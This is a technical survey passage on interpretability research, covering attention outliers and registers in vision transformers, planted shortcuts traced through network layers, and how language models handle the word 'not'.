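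The separate processing in the table comes from Marouani and colleagues, who tested where in the stack it helps. They noticed that the layer normalisation just before attention already separates CLS from the patches, so they gave the two separate normalisation settings in all 24 blocks of a DINOv2 network. This raised its average segmentation score from 64.5 to 65.6 mIoU. Adding separate weights in the first half of the network gave 65.7, but adding them in the second half instead gave 64.5, cancelling the gain. The best version scored 66.6 and separated only the weights that prepare the inputs to attention, in only the first third of the blocks.

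Point-in-Box is low in the late blocks, but intervening near the start was most effective. ImageNet accuracy was between 85.0% and 85.4% in all these versions and did not indicate which blocks mattered.

### A flaw or a harmless place to store information

Darcet and colleagues wrote that storing global information is "not bad in itself", and objected only to the network storing it in the patches. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, provide the best evidence that the storage is useful. In an OpenCLIP network, they traced the outliers to fewer than ten neurons in the feed-forward part of block 6. By editing the activations of such neurons, they could move the outliers to any patch, or to a blank token added after training. Accuracy didn't change when they moved the outliers to the blank token, but it fell by about 20% when they suppressed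 the outliers altogether.

The network therefore uses what the outliers contain, but their location affects only tasks that use the patches, not classification. When Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers of a DINOv2 network out of the image patches, its segmentation score on ADE20K rose from 48.2 to 49.1 mIoU, the same as for a network trained with registers.

Outliers are also less uniform than the early work suggested. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2 network but found that they don't hold for every network. Some small networks have outliers, while DINO and two smaller sizes of DINOv2 don't. In the second-largest DINOv2 network, CLS sometimes attended strongly to patches whose vectors were not especially long. In PVT, a design that shrinks the image in stages, the outliers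 were less useful than ordinary patches for identifying the picture, but their positions could be determined perfectly from their vectors.

Baxevanakis and colleagues also compared released DINOv2 networks with and without registers. The largest network's accuracy was 86.9% without registers and 87.3% with them, and the smallest network's was 81.2% without and 81.7% with. The smallest had no outliers to remove, so something other than removing outliers may explain the small gain in accuracy.

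Point-in-Box is an even less direct sign of a flaw. It depends on only one patch per picture, so a network could describe 195 patches perfectly, keep its summary in one patch of sky and score zero. Su's early blocks show the opposite, with high Point-in-Box scores and poor segmentation.

A patch vector can also benefit from information about the whole picture. In *CODI*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a DINOv2 network made most of its segmentation errors on patches that received little attention from CLS. They changed the training target for each hidden patch so that 10% of it came from the teacher's CLS output. In a small network, this raised segmentation on Pascal VOC from 68.3 to 73.1 mIoU and slightly improved accuracy. A 20% share gave 71.5 mIoU, and a 50% share gave 60.5, well below the original. In shorter runs, CLS outputs from a random other picture helped much less than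 those from the same picture, so most of the benefit came from the content of the CLS output.

This result doesn't fit well with the view that global information contaminates the patches. It suggests that the effect depends on how much global information a patch's vector holds and whether that information suits the patch's location. A patch on a bus wheel is easier to label if its vector also indicates that the picture contains a bus, but a patch of sky beside the bus is no easier to label if its vector resembles that of a bus.

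A low Point-in-Box score is therefore a reason to examine a network's patch vectors, but it doesn't show that they are bad. The segmentation results are the evidence of harm, above all the rise from 10.7 to 75.8 mIoU with no change in accuracy. By the four tests of soundness, the classifier's information about the object is decodable and used, and the masking test suggests that it doesn't depend on the background. But the information is poorly organised, because the same vector has to encode both a patch of sky and a dog elsewhere in the image.

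### Uses for which the difference matters

Most of the remedies changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, so none of this makes much difference to someone who only wants to sort photographs by subject. The remedies matter more in systems that use the patch vectors, for example to find objects that the user names. When Shi and colleagues used LaSt-ViT in such a detector, its score on kinds of object missing from its training rose from 17.5 to 33.3.

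The difference also matters when people use attention to explain a decision. If a map of where CLS attends has a bright spot on an empty wall, the spot may only show where the network stores its summary. A user could wrongly conclude that the network based its answer on the wall. Blanking out the wall and classifying the picture again would be a better check.

In medicine, a network may be used mainly for its patch representations. *HERO* (2026) describes a network for analysing cancer tissue under the microscope. Segmentation depends on local structure that long training erodes, so the developers trained the network for another 20,000 steps with Gram anchoring, using a version from before the decline as the reference.

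## Planted shortcuts traced block by block

Blanking out part of a picture can show whether a trained classifier depends on the background, but not which blocks learned to depend on it. To find that out, researchers can plant a shortcut in the training pictures and compare the resulting network with one trained without it. In *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) began by doing this with convolutional networks, adding a patch-like pattern to the pictures. Which layers were harmed depended on the pattern. Deeper layers were affected more when it appeared in every picture of a category, and also when it appeared in only one category. They then extended the method to three kinds of shortcut and to a small vision transformer.

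### Watermarks, backgrounds and hair colour

The first shortcut is a watermark. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten categories, such as ships and frogs. The researchers added handwritten digits that helped reveal each photograph's category, and they made a weak and a strong version of this shortcut.

The second shortcut is the background in Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto scenes of land or water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that only 240 of the 4,795 pictures in the standard training set show a landbird on water or a waterbird on land. A network can therefore classify 95% of the training pictures correctly from the background alone.

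The third shortcut uses CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The researchers added nothing to the pictures but chose the training photographs so that hair colour and gender went together.

The four networks tested were DeiT-Ti, a vision transformer with about 5 million parameters; ResNet-18 and VGG-11, two older convolutional networks; and ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network. In the main experiments, all four were pretrained on ImageNet, then trained further on either clean or skewed pictures. The table shows their error rates on clean test pictures after each kind of training, for the versions in which the shortcut was common.

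| Network | CIFAR-10, strong watermark | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 3.4% → 17.5% | 2.0% → 19.9% | 5.8% → 20.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 4.3% → 25.3% | 2.1% → 18.2% | 5.9% → 19.4% |
| VGG-11 | 7.2% → 52.4% | 2.5% → 25.3% | 6.0% → 21.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 1.9% → 11.6% | 0.8% → 10.9% | 5.8% → 20.8% |

The order reversed on CIFAR-10 pictures that all carried the helpful watermark. The skewed DeiT-Ti got 0.3% wrong, compared with 3.4% for the clean one. The skewed network would therefore score higher on a benchmark drawn from the same skewed source, even though it makes five times as many mistakes on ordinary pictures.

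### A clean network and its partly skewed twin

To trace the damage, the researchers divided each network into six segments, starting with the input layer and ending with the classification layer. DeiT-Ti has 12 transformer blocks, so a segment can contain several of them, and the measurements don't isolate individual blocks.

They then trained two networks side by side. In the first, the clean network, every segment learned from clean pictures. The second, its twin, shared some chosen segments with the clean network, so those segments never learned from the shortcut. The twin's other segments learned from skewed pictures and had to work with the shared segments' outputs. After training, the researchers tested the twin on clean pictures and compared it with the clean network and with one trained entirely on skewed pictures.

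Sharing segments during training lets the rest of the twin adapt to them. Moving a segment from a finished clean network into a finished skewed one would be simpler, but each segment learns to use the output of the one before it, so the transplant could fail just because the segment didn't match its new network.

Training the two networks at the same time also matters. If the clean segments were already trained, the others would receive mature features from the first step and might rely less on the shortcut, which would make the clean segments look more protective than they are.

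The first measure, spurious feature encoding, is the share of the damage that disappears when a set of segments stays clean:

encoding = (skewed error − twin's error) / (skewed error − clean error)

Suppose the clean network gets 5% of clean pictures wrong, the fully skewed network gets 25% wrong, and a twin whose first three segments are clean gets 17% wrong. The shortcut adds 20 percentage points of error in total, and keeping those segments clean removes 8 of them, so the encoding for those segments is 8/20, or 40%.

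The second measure, core feature forgetting, reverses the arrangement. The twin now shares the chosen segments with the skewed network, and its other segments learn from clean pictures, where the shortcut is no help. If errors remain, the skewed segments have stopped supplying something the others need:

forgetting = (twin's error − clean error) / (skewed error − clean error)

If this second twin got 7% wrong, forgetting in its first three segments would be 2/20, or 10%. The encoding and forgetting figures for the same segments come from different twins, so they need not add up to a fixed total.

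### No single segment explains the damage

The researchers first kept one segment of DeiT-Ti clean at a time. With the strong watermark, encoding was 33.5%, 42.9%, 48.8% and 25.4% for the four middle segments and about zero for the first and last. No segment came near 100%, and the six figures total about 151%. Forgetting was at most 1.0% in any segment and totaled about 3% across all six.

Such totals are possible because segments depend on one another. If the shortcut has to pass through two segments in a row to reach the answer, keeping either one clean blocks it completely, so each scores 100% and the total is 200%. If either segment could pick up the shortcut alone, keeping just one clean would change nothing, and both would score zero. The tiny forgetting figures suggest something like the second case, with the other five segments able to learn to compensate when only one has learned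 from skewed pictures.

For DeiT-Ti, the encoding figures add up to almost exactly 100% on Waterbirds but only 15% on CelebA, so the sum is unreliable even if it looks sensible on one dataset. In VGG-11 on CelebA, keeping the fifth segment clean raised the error from 21.3% to 32.5%. The researchers attribute this to the clean segment being poorly suited to carrying the shortcut, which led the other segments to mix the shortcut with the useful features and spoil them.

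The claim that no segment stands out is strongest for the transformer. In ConvNeXt-T, keeping the fourth segment clean removed about 76% of the damage from the strong watermark and 78% from the backgrounds, so that segment could reasonably be considered the main source. However, keeping the fifth segment clean also removed 44% and 51%, so the segments' effects overlap in this network too.

### Early encoding and late forgetting

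To account for these interactions, the researchers kept the first segment clean, then the first two, and so on up to all six. The table shows how much of the encoding each added segment contributed, and each row adds up to about 100%.

| Network and dataset | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti, CIFAR-10 (strong) | 1.1% | 40.3% | 39.5% | 15.1% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-Ti, Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 30.3% | 24.6% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
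| DeiT-Ti, CelebA | 2.0% | 5.1% | 8.7% | 18.5% | 58.9% | 7.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (strong) | 2.4% | 10.5% | 26.1% | 45.6% | 15.7% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 6.7% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 27.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-18, CelebA | 0.7% | −3.2% | 9.2% | 23.0% | 64.5% | 6.2% |

DeiT-Ti encoded the watermark early, with 81% of the encoding in the first three segments, compared with 39% in ResNet-18, 30% in ConvNeXt-T and 19% in VGG-11. This may be because attention has a longer reach. In CelebA, by contrast, the fifth segment contributed about 60% in all four networks. Hair colour and gender probably take more processing to recognise than a digit does.

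Forgetting came later, mostly in the last segment, which in DeiT-Ti contributed 80.6% of it on CIFAR-10, 68.6% on Waterbirds and 84.7% on CelebA. The fifth segment contributed most of the rest. The researchers conclude that a network first encodes the shortcut and then, because the shortcut predicts the answer so well, progressively loses the features it should have used. This is a fair summary of the watermark results, but it fits CelebA less well because the encoding there also happened late.

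The location of the encoding depended mostly on the dataset and the type of network, which together explained 83.8% of its variation. The most important factors for forgetting were how common the shortcut was and the choice of optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights), which together explained 57.0% of the variation in forgetting.

The same architecture can also learn the same kind of shortcut in a different place, depending on its starting weights. When DeiT-Ti learned from the strong watermark without pretraining on ImageNet, its first segment contributed 23.7% of the encoding, compared with 1.1% with that pretraining. With the weak watermark, the first segment contributed 75.3%.

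### Useful features that the classifier ignores

Most of the forgetting occurs in the last segment, which is the classification layer and not a transformer block. For the strong watermark, the blocks of the skewed DeiT-Ti were therefore in much better condition than its 17.5% error suggests. Training only the last layer on clean pictures would reduce the error to about 6%.

Kirichenko and colleagues had already found this in a larger convolutional network, ResNet-50. They trained it on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird matched its background. On new pictures, it got only 38.4% right for the combination of bird and background it handled worst. On plain grey backgrounds, it got about 94% right for the harder type of bird, compared with 95.5% for a network trained only on grey backgrounds. It could recognise the birds, but gave the background too much weight. Retraining the last layer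 on a small set of pictures in which bird type and background were unrelated corrected much of this.

Another experiment was designed to make the useful feature as easy to ignore as possible. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder in the bottom half. When the two always matched in training, the network relied entirely on the digit and got every picture in the worst group wrong. A probe could still recover the bottom half well when it contained another digit or an item of clothing. The probe did much worse when the bottom half was a photograph of a car or truck, so in that case the useful feature may have been missing.

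*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) supports the more optimistic reading. It examined a training method that concentrates on the groups with the worst results. The method beat ordinary training by a wide margin, mainly because its last layer weighted the features better. The features learned by the two methods were about equally good.

However, *Freeze then Train* (2022) argues that ordinary training learns the useful feature well only if that feature is much less noisy than the shortcut. When the useful feature is noisier, training can leave the network with worse features than it had after pretraining. This could happen with a diagnosis that even experts find hard to read from an X-ray, if the hospital's name is printed clearly in the corner.

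In terms of the four tests, then, a skewed network's blocks often contain a decodable representation of the bird that the answer hardly uses.

### Predicting which interventions work

If the measurements show where a shortcut develops, they should help people decide where to intervene. The researchers tested this by retraining DeiT-Ti, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on skewed pictures while changing the training settings for one segment or two neighbouring ones. They raised or lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, by a factor of three, and weight decay by a factor of ten. In a separate experiment, they trained the whole network briefly and then froze every segment except one.

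They then used a regression to see how well encoding and forgetting accounted for the success of each change.

| Change to the chosen segments | Variation in success explained | Were the measures significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | 36% | Yes |
| Lower learning rate | 54% | Yes |
| Stronger weight decay | 7% | No |
| Weaker weight decay | 5% | No |
| Freezing all segments but one | 32% | Yes |

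These results are modest. The regression also included whether a segment was first or last, so the percentages don't reflect encoding and forgetting alone. It was fitted to the same results it explains, so it is unclear how well it would predict the effect of freezing a segment in a new network or dataset. The researchers conclude that such interventions should be chosen separately for each dataset and architecture.

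This is discouraging for anyone hoping to repair a network by finding its one bad block. The measurements also require a clean version of the training data, and someone who had that could often just train on it. The measurements are therefore more useful for studying how shortcuts develop than for diagnosing a network already in use.

It is unclear how far the findings extend to large models. The networks are small, the tasks are all image classification, and the researchers created the skews deliberately. A model trained on a large part of the internet has probably picked up thousands of weaker coincidences, which may interact in ways that a single strong one does not.

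### Removing a shortcut from a trained network

A shortcut may influence a finished network's answer through only a few components, even if many blocks take part in learning it. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this in OpenCLIP, the network that matches pictures with captions. Using pictures of birds on mismatched backgrounds, they compared how much each attention head contributed to right and wrong answers. They then replaced the output of the few suspicious heads with its average. In the smallest network, this raised accuracy in the worst group of Waterbirds from 49.7% to 62.5%. Also strengthening the features in other heads that distinguish the birds raised it to 73.3%, while making both changes in randomly chosen heads lowered it to 36.9%.

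A shortcut can therefore be partly local, although the worst group was still 13 points below the average after the suspicious heads were switched off. The search also favoured late blocks, because it measured each head's direct contribution to the output, and early heads mostly act through later ones. Yeo and colleagues found that another head mattered much more for recognising the background than the ones they had switched off. They infer that the suspicious heads link backgrounds to types of bird, which would explain how switching them off can help without erasing the model's information about the background.

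Working on one block at a time had a smaller effect. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), the researchers split each block's activations into thousands of features and switched off those that responded to the shortcut. When no losses were allowed elsewhere, the best result on Waterbirds came after the third of 12 blocks and raised the worst group's accuracy only from 22.4% to 24.6%. On CelebA, where the task was to identify gender and the shortcut was blond hair, the best results came after the eighth and ninth blocks and raised the worst group's accuracy from 77.8% to 81.1%. That group's scores are all multiples of 1/180, so the gain was probably six more photographs classified correctly.

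The order still matches the DeiT-Ti results, where backgrounds entered earlier than hair colour and gender. Joseph and colleagues suggest that early blocks are the best place to remove diffuse features such as backgrounds, before they become entangled with other features. The match is encouraging because both the network and the method were different, but the gains are too small to establish which block is best.

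The evidence from chest X-rays is less clear. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) found a head that attended strongly to the corner of 123 out of 200 X-rays, where hospitals often stamp text. When the researchers painted over the corner of those images, the head attended about 1.5 times as much to the lungs. But switching it off in a network trained to diagnose X-rays changed 4.9% of the diagnoses for those 123 images and 5.2% for the other 77. Switching off three such heads changed 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively.

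Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other heads carry the same information, but the results would fit equally well if the stamped text had little effect on the diagnosis. Painting over the text would remove the information from every head at once, so checking whether the diagnosis then changes would help to decide between the two explanations.

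## Language models whose late attention overrides the word not

A network can contain both a correct mechanism and a shortcut, and its answer then depends on which has more influence. This happens when language models process the word "not". In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models, each with roughly 7 billion parameters, sentences to complete. The models made errors such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". The middle blocks often represented the right kind of answer, but attention in later blocks pushed the output towards the wrong one.

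### Sensitive to "not", but often wrong

The researchers wrote 81 pairs of questions by hand and used GPT-4 to expand the set to 162. They put each pair into four templates, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. Each pair has a positive prompt, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", and a negated one, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". It also has two candidate answers, here "frog" and "dog".

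Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model scores the right candidate above the wrong one, so guessing would get 50%. Llama 3.1 8B got 95.2% of the positive prompts right but only 50.5% of the negated ones.

To check whether the models were ignoring "not" altogether, Zhou and colleagues also measured sensitivity. Let the lead of "dog" be its score minus the score of "frog". A model is sensitive on a pair of prompts if

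lead of "dog" on the negated prompt > lead of "dog" on the positive prompt

Suppose a model scores "frog" 9 and "dog" 4 on the positive prompt, then "frog" 7 and "dog" 6 on the negated one. The score for "dog" minus the score for "frog" rises from −5 to −1, so the model is sensitive to the negation, but it still answers "frog". Llama 3.1 was sensitive in this sense on 97.4% of the pairs.

Sensitivity is a much easier test than accuracy, because any change in the right direction counts. The positive prompts also have "indeed" where the negated ones have "not", so part of the change may come from "indeed" making "frog" more likely. But sensitivity would be near 50% if the changes were random, and all six models scored above 95%.

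Llama 3.1 would score 72.9% on all the prompts combined, the same as a model that got 72.9% of both the positive and the negated prompts right. Its errors on negation would barely lower its score on a benchmark with few negated questions. If one question in 20 contained a negation, it would score 93.0%, only 2.2 points less than if it handled negated questions as well as positive ones.

### Restricting attention in the later blocks

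To find the source of the wrong answers, Zhou and colleagues limited what could reach the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Attention there can normally draw on every earlier word. From a chosen block onwards, they restricted it to its own position and the first token, a start marker with no meaning. The last position then received nothing more from "amphibian", but the feed-forward parts continued to process what had already arrived. The intervention is relatively mild, because attention at the last position already gave those two tokens between 64% and 80% of its weight on average.

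The researchers tried different starting blocks and reported the best result for each model.

| Model | Positive prompts | Negated prompts | Negated prompts, restricted attention | First restricted block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
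| Mistral 7B | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to shortcut attention heads, which promote words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog", even when the sentence rules them out. The fault seems to lie in attention rather than in the later blocks as a whole. When the researchers used the logit lens to skip the later blocks, Llama 3.1 scored only 53.6% on negated prompts, so its later feed-forward layers probably help.

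When the researchers restricted attention from the best starting block onward, accuracy on positive prompts fell only slightly. But the test compares just two candidate words, so it doesn't show whether a model could still write a coherent paragraph with its later attention restricted.

The gains are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best starting block using results from the same prompts. With 162 distinct questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Chance could therefore explain part of the 8-point gains in the two Qwen models, but it is unlikely to explain the 17-point gain in Llama 3.1 or the 21-point gain in Mistral. Even after the intervention, every model got nearly a third or more of the negated prompts wrong, so later attention can't be the only problem.

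Zhou and colleagues traced the bias to pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, by testing copies of OLMo 2 saved along the way. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early on, then rose again and levelled off. Random guessing would have kept accuracy near 50%, so the fall suggests that OLMo 2 had become systematically biased towards the positive answer. The tests measured only the model's answers, so they don't show when particular attention heads began to cause them.

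### A representation of "not an amphibian"

If restricting later attention improves the answers, the earlier blocks must already have supplied useful information. Zhou and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 and Mistral, attention in the early blocks copies information about "not" to the phrase it negates. By block 4, a simple classifier could use the activations at "amphibian" to detect almost perfectly whether the prompt was negated.

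That shows only that the information can be decoded. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers ran a negated prompt but, in a few neighbouring blocks, replaced the attention output at the last position with the output from the matching positive prompt. They also restricted attention in a few blocks at a time. Both interventions caused the most errors in the middle blocks, around block 14 in Llama 3.1. Restricting attention around block 17 instead improved accuracy, so attention there had been lowering it. Restricting attention in much later blocks made little difference.

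A model could handle "not an amphibian" by suppression, representing animals in general and lowering the scores of amphibians, or by construction, building a representation of the whole phrase that directly favours, say, mammals. Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the attention outputs of the middle blocks and found signs of both. The outputs favoured "solid" for "not gas" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". As judged by another language model, the most favoured words included some related to the negated phrase for over 80% of the prompts, and the most suppressed words included some related to the original phrase for over 30%.

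The 80% figure is generous because the judge looked at the top ten words from each of nine blocks, and one related word among those 90 was enough. The finding that such words were most common at block 14, where the interventions did the most harm, is more convincing. The evidence that later feed-forward parts then turn the representation into an answer is weaker. The researchers examined about 20 prompts by hand and found interpretable features that promoted the answer in eight of them.

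*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for the role of the middle blocks. Using 12,000 pairs of sentences, the study found that a few attention heads, mainly in layers 4 to 6 of a small, older model, did most of the negation processing.

### Actor names in film reviews

The shortcut in the negation study arose by itself during pre-training. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) deliberately added a shortcut to the training data, as Tsoy and Konstantinov had done with pictures, and traced it to individual attention heads. They trained GPT-2 to label short extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced an actor's name with a chosen name, such as Morgan Freeman, in a few of the positive training reviews, and inserted a different chosen name in a few of the negative ones.

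The result barely shows up in an ordinary test. The researchers trained one network with the planted names in 0.01% of its reviews and another with them in 1%. On reviews with their original names, the two networks averaged 78.0% and 78.2% accuracy. When the researchers inserted Morgan Freeman's name into negative reviews, the first network still got 78.2% right, but the second got only 1.3%.

The researchers looked for the components responsible by swapping activations between reviews containing a planted name and copies containing a random one. Three attention heads in the last two blocks had the largest direct effect on the label. These heads used information that the feed-forward parts, above all the first, had added at the name's position. Transferring only the activations along this route into reviews with a random name reproduced 57% to 69% of the shortcut's effect.

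Suppose a review reads "It stars Morgan Freeman, but I fell asleep". Attention in GPT-2 reaches only backwards, so the vector at "Freeman" can't reflect "but I fell asleep", yet the three heads use it as evidence that the review is positive. Eshuijs and colleagues call this a premature decision. "Premature contribution" might be a better term, because the heads add it to the final score at the end of the prompt, where other heads can still use the whole review.

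The researchers turned this finding into a method for detecting shortcuts, called head-based token attribution. It first selects the heads whose output most strongly favours one label over the other. Each word then gets a score:

score of a word = sum over the selected heads of (attention to the word × how strongly the information copied from it favours a label)

This needs only one run of the model, whereas LIME, an established alternative, has to run it on many altered copies of the text. The two methods ranked planted names above random ones about equally well, but the new one left a wider gap between the scores of the two groups, which makes it easier to set a threshold. It also found a shortcut that nobody had planted, the rating "4/10" at the end of a review. However, a high score can be misleading if, for example, the vector at a full stop has collected the meaning of the whole sentence.

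Finally, Eshuijs and colleagues switched off the heads they had identified. The table shows accuracy before and after.

| Reviews | Original name | Name planted in positive reviews | Name planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 82.5% → 82.2% | 97.7% → 89.4% | 62.9% → 81.4% |
| Negative | 72.5% → 73.1% | 31.6% → 61.8% | 88.7% → 74.8% |

A misleading name had lowered the network's accuracy by an average of 30 percentage points, but without these heads it lowered accuracy by only 6. Accuracy with the original names hardly changed, so the rest of the network could classify reviews reasonably well on its own. Accuracy fell where the planted name had pointed to the right label, as it should if the shortcut is gone.

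This worked much better than in the X-ray network of Muhumuza and Kalenzi, where switching off three suspected heads had no effect specific to the images with stamped text. The difference may be partly due to how often a shortcut appears in training. In GPT-2, fewer components processed the planted names when those names had appeared more often. Too many heads may therefore process the weaker coincidences in ordinary text for this remedy to work.

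### Late suppression and late correction in other tasks

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, describe a similar conflict in letter counting. They asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than guessing. Yet in most blocks, a probe at the end of the word recovered the right count with over 80% accuracy. The last block or two then lowered the probability of the right answer, as measured with the logit lens. In a small Qwen2.5 model, the last block's attention lowered it by about 9 percentage points and its feed-forward part by another 8.

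This is weaker evidence of a masked mechanism than the negation study provides, because it shows only that a probe could decode the right count. The probe was also less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so some of the information may never have reached that position. *CoRect* (2026) reports that in over 56% of the errors it examined, the right answer had ranked highly in an intermediate block. But wrong answers can also rank highly in intermediate blocks and then drop, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often that happens.

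Late blocks can also correct mistakes. In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) tested 17 models on pairs of sentences that differ in a word such as "not". The middle blocks often favoured the wrong answer, but the late blocks reversed this, and the models answered correctly at least 97% of the time. Deng then removed the contributions of the last 15% of blocks in a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on these pairs fell only from 98% to 95%. But the model changed its answer on 11% of the pairs where the middle blocks had favoured the wrong answer most strongly, and on none of the pairs where they had favoured it least.

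Restricting late attention could remove a correction in some models, so it is not a general cure for errors with negation. Deng also found that the logit lens greatly exaggerated a Llama model's lean toward the wrong answer. The lens gave 0.72, but a direct test, which moved the activations into a neutral prompt to see what answer they produced, gave 0.023. This is a reason not to rely on the lens alone when comparing models.

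### Larger and newer models

All six models in the negation study are small by current standards, and none had been trained to follow instructions. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Thinh Hung Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and sometimes less, and that only instruction training reduced the problem.

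Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They tested eight instruction-trained models on questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then on negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave a different answer to the negated one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer 48.0% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 60.3%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the figure rose with size, from 39.1% for the model with 4 billion parameters to 47.4% with 12 billion and 62.6% with 27 billion.

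The failure therefore persists, although within the Gemma family larger models seem to fail less. But the questions are odd. Someone who asks what is not the capital of Spain may well have made a typo, and a model trained to be helpful could reasonably answer "Madrid". Zhou and colleagues' sentences are more natural, because people do ask for lists of animals that are not amphibians.

It is less clear that the same mechanism is responsible. Yoon and colleagues looked inside four of the open models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, and propose a different explanation. In their account, certain heads normally retrieve "Madrid", and negation reduces their attention to "Spain". Other components keep the answer within the category of cities, and some neurons promote a favoured alternative, such as "Paris". The errors occur when this correction is too weak. For example, negation cut one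 head's attention to the words that carry the answer from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when the answer stayed the same.

The two explanations are partly compatible, since a correction is too weak only relative to whatever supports the original answer. They differ more on whether the mechanism is sound. The neurons that Yoon and colleagues found tended to promote the same few alternatives whatever the original answer was. If the city they promote most is Paris, this helps with "not the capital of Spain" but not with "not the capital of France". In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the answer changed 53.2% of the time when the original answer was not the most promoted alternative, and 34.2% when it was. The studies may differ because of the questions they used. "Not a gas" has natural opposites that a model can represent, while "not the capital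 of Spain" leaves almost everything open.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found a comparable mixture in everyday reasoning, such as judging whether a painting is still to the north of someone who turns around. Some neurons in the language models responded to a problem's structure and others to its content. The neurons that responded to content were mainly responsible for the models' human-like pattern of answers, including the mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 got 90% and 87% of the problems right, compared with 71% for people, so stronger models make fewer such mistakes. Their scores alone don't show whether they rely more on structure or have learned better associations.

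Yoon and colleagues' attempts to repair the Gemma model illustrate the same difficulty. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples with correct alternative answers raised the share of changed answers from 58.1% to 96.8% on questions from the training dataset. But the model then kept giving the same few alternatives. When the original answer was the alternative it gave most often, the share of changed answers fell from 34.2% to 18.8%. The researchers' own method strengthens the change that negation already causes, and strengthens it more when the model is more confident of its original answer. This method changed 96.6% of answers overall, produced far more varied alternatives, and raised the share in those cases to 40.2%.

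## What the late blocks of large language models add

In sentences that researchers wrote to set two answers against each other, attention in some late blocks can override a correct reading of the word "not", and other late blocks can correct a wrong one. On more ordinary tasks, the late blocks of a language model seem mainly to adjust the probabilities of the next token, using information that earlier blocks have collected. Some researchers consider this a poor use of half the network.

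### Embeddings from the middle of the stack

A language model can also turn a whole text into a single vector, called an embedding. A program can sort or group texts by comparing their embeddings. People usually take the embedding from the last block. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested embeddings from every block on 32 tasks, including classifying, clustering and reranking texts. Their models included Pythia and Llama 3, which generate text; BERT, which fills in missing words; and Mamba, which is not a transformer.

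On nearly every task, some intermediate block beat the last one. The average gain from using the best block ranged from 2% to 16%, and that block was often about halfway through the model. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) had already found a gain of at least 2% on 32 such tasks. Picking the best of many intermediate blocks after seeing the scores biases the comparison against the last block, which has only one score. That bias could explain a gain of 2%, but probably not one of 16%.

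To explain the pattern, Skean and colleagues measured three properties of the vectors at each depth. The first is entropy, which is high if the vectors spread over many directions and low if they crowd into a few. If p1, p2 and so on are the shares of the vectors' total squared length along each principal direction, then

entropy = −(p1 ln p1 + p2 ln p2 + …)

Four equal shares give an entropy of 1.39. Shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.94, and a single direction gives zero.

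The second property is curvature, the average angle between one step and the next along the path formed by the vectors of successive tokens. A straight path has a curvature of zero, and one that turns a right angle at every token has a curvature of 1.57 (90 degrees in radians). The third is invariance to small changes. The researchers altered each text slightly, for example by swapping characters, and checked whether two altered versions of a text stayed closer to each other than to other texts.

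In Pythia, the entropy within a text dipped sharply in the middle blocks, and dipped further in larger models. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, all the measures tracked task performance, and curvature and two of the invariance measures were among those that tracked it most closely. This gives the measures only limited support, because any two quantities that change gradually with depth tend to correlate. Entropy is also hard to use as a measure of quality. The paper's theory links high entropy across texts to robust representations, yet Pythia's best embeddings come from around the depth where entropy within each text is low.

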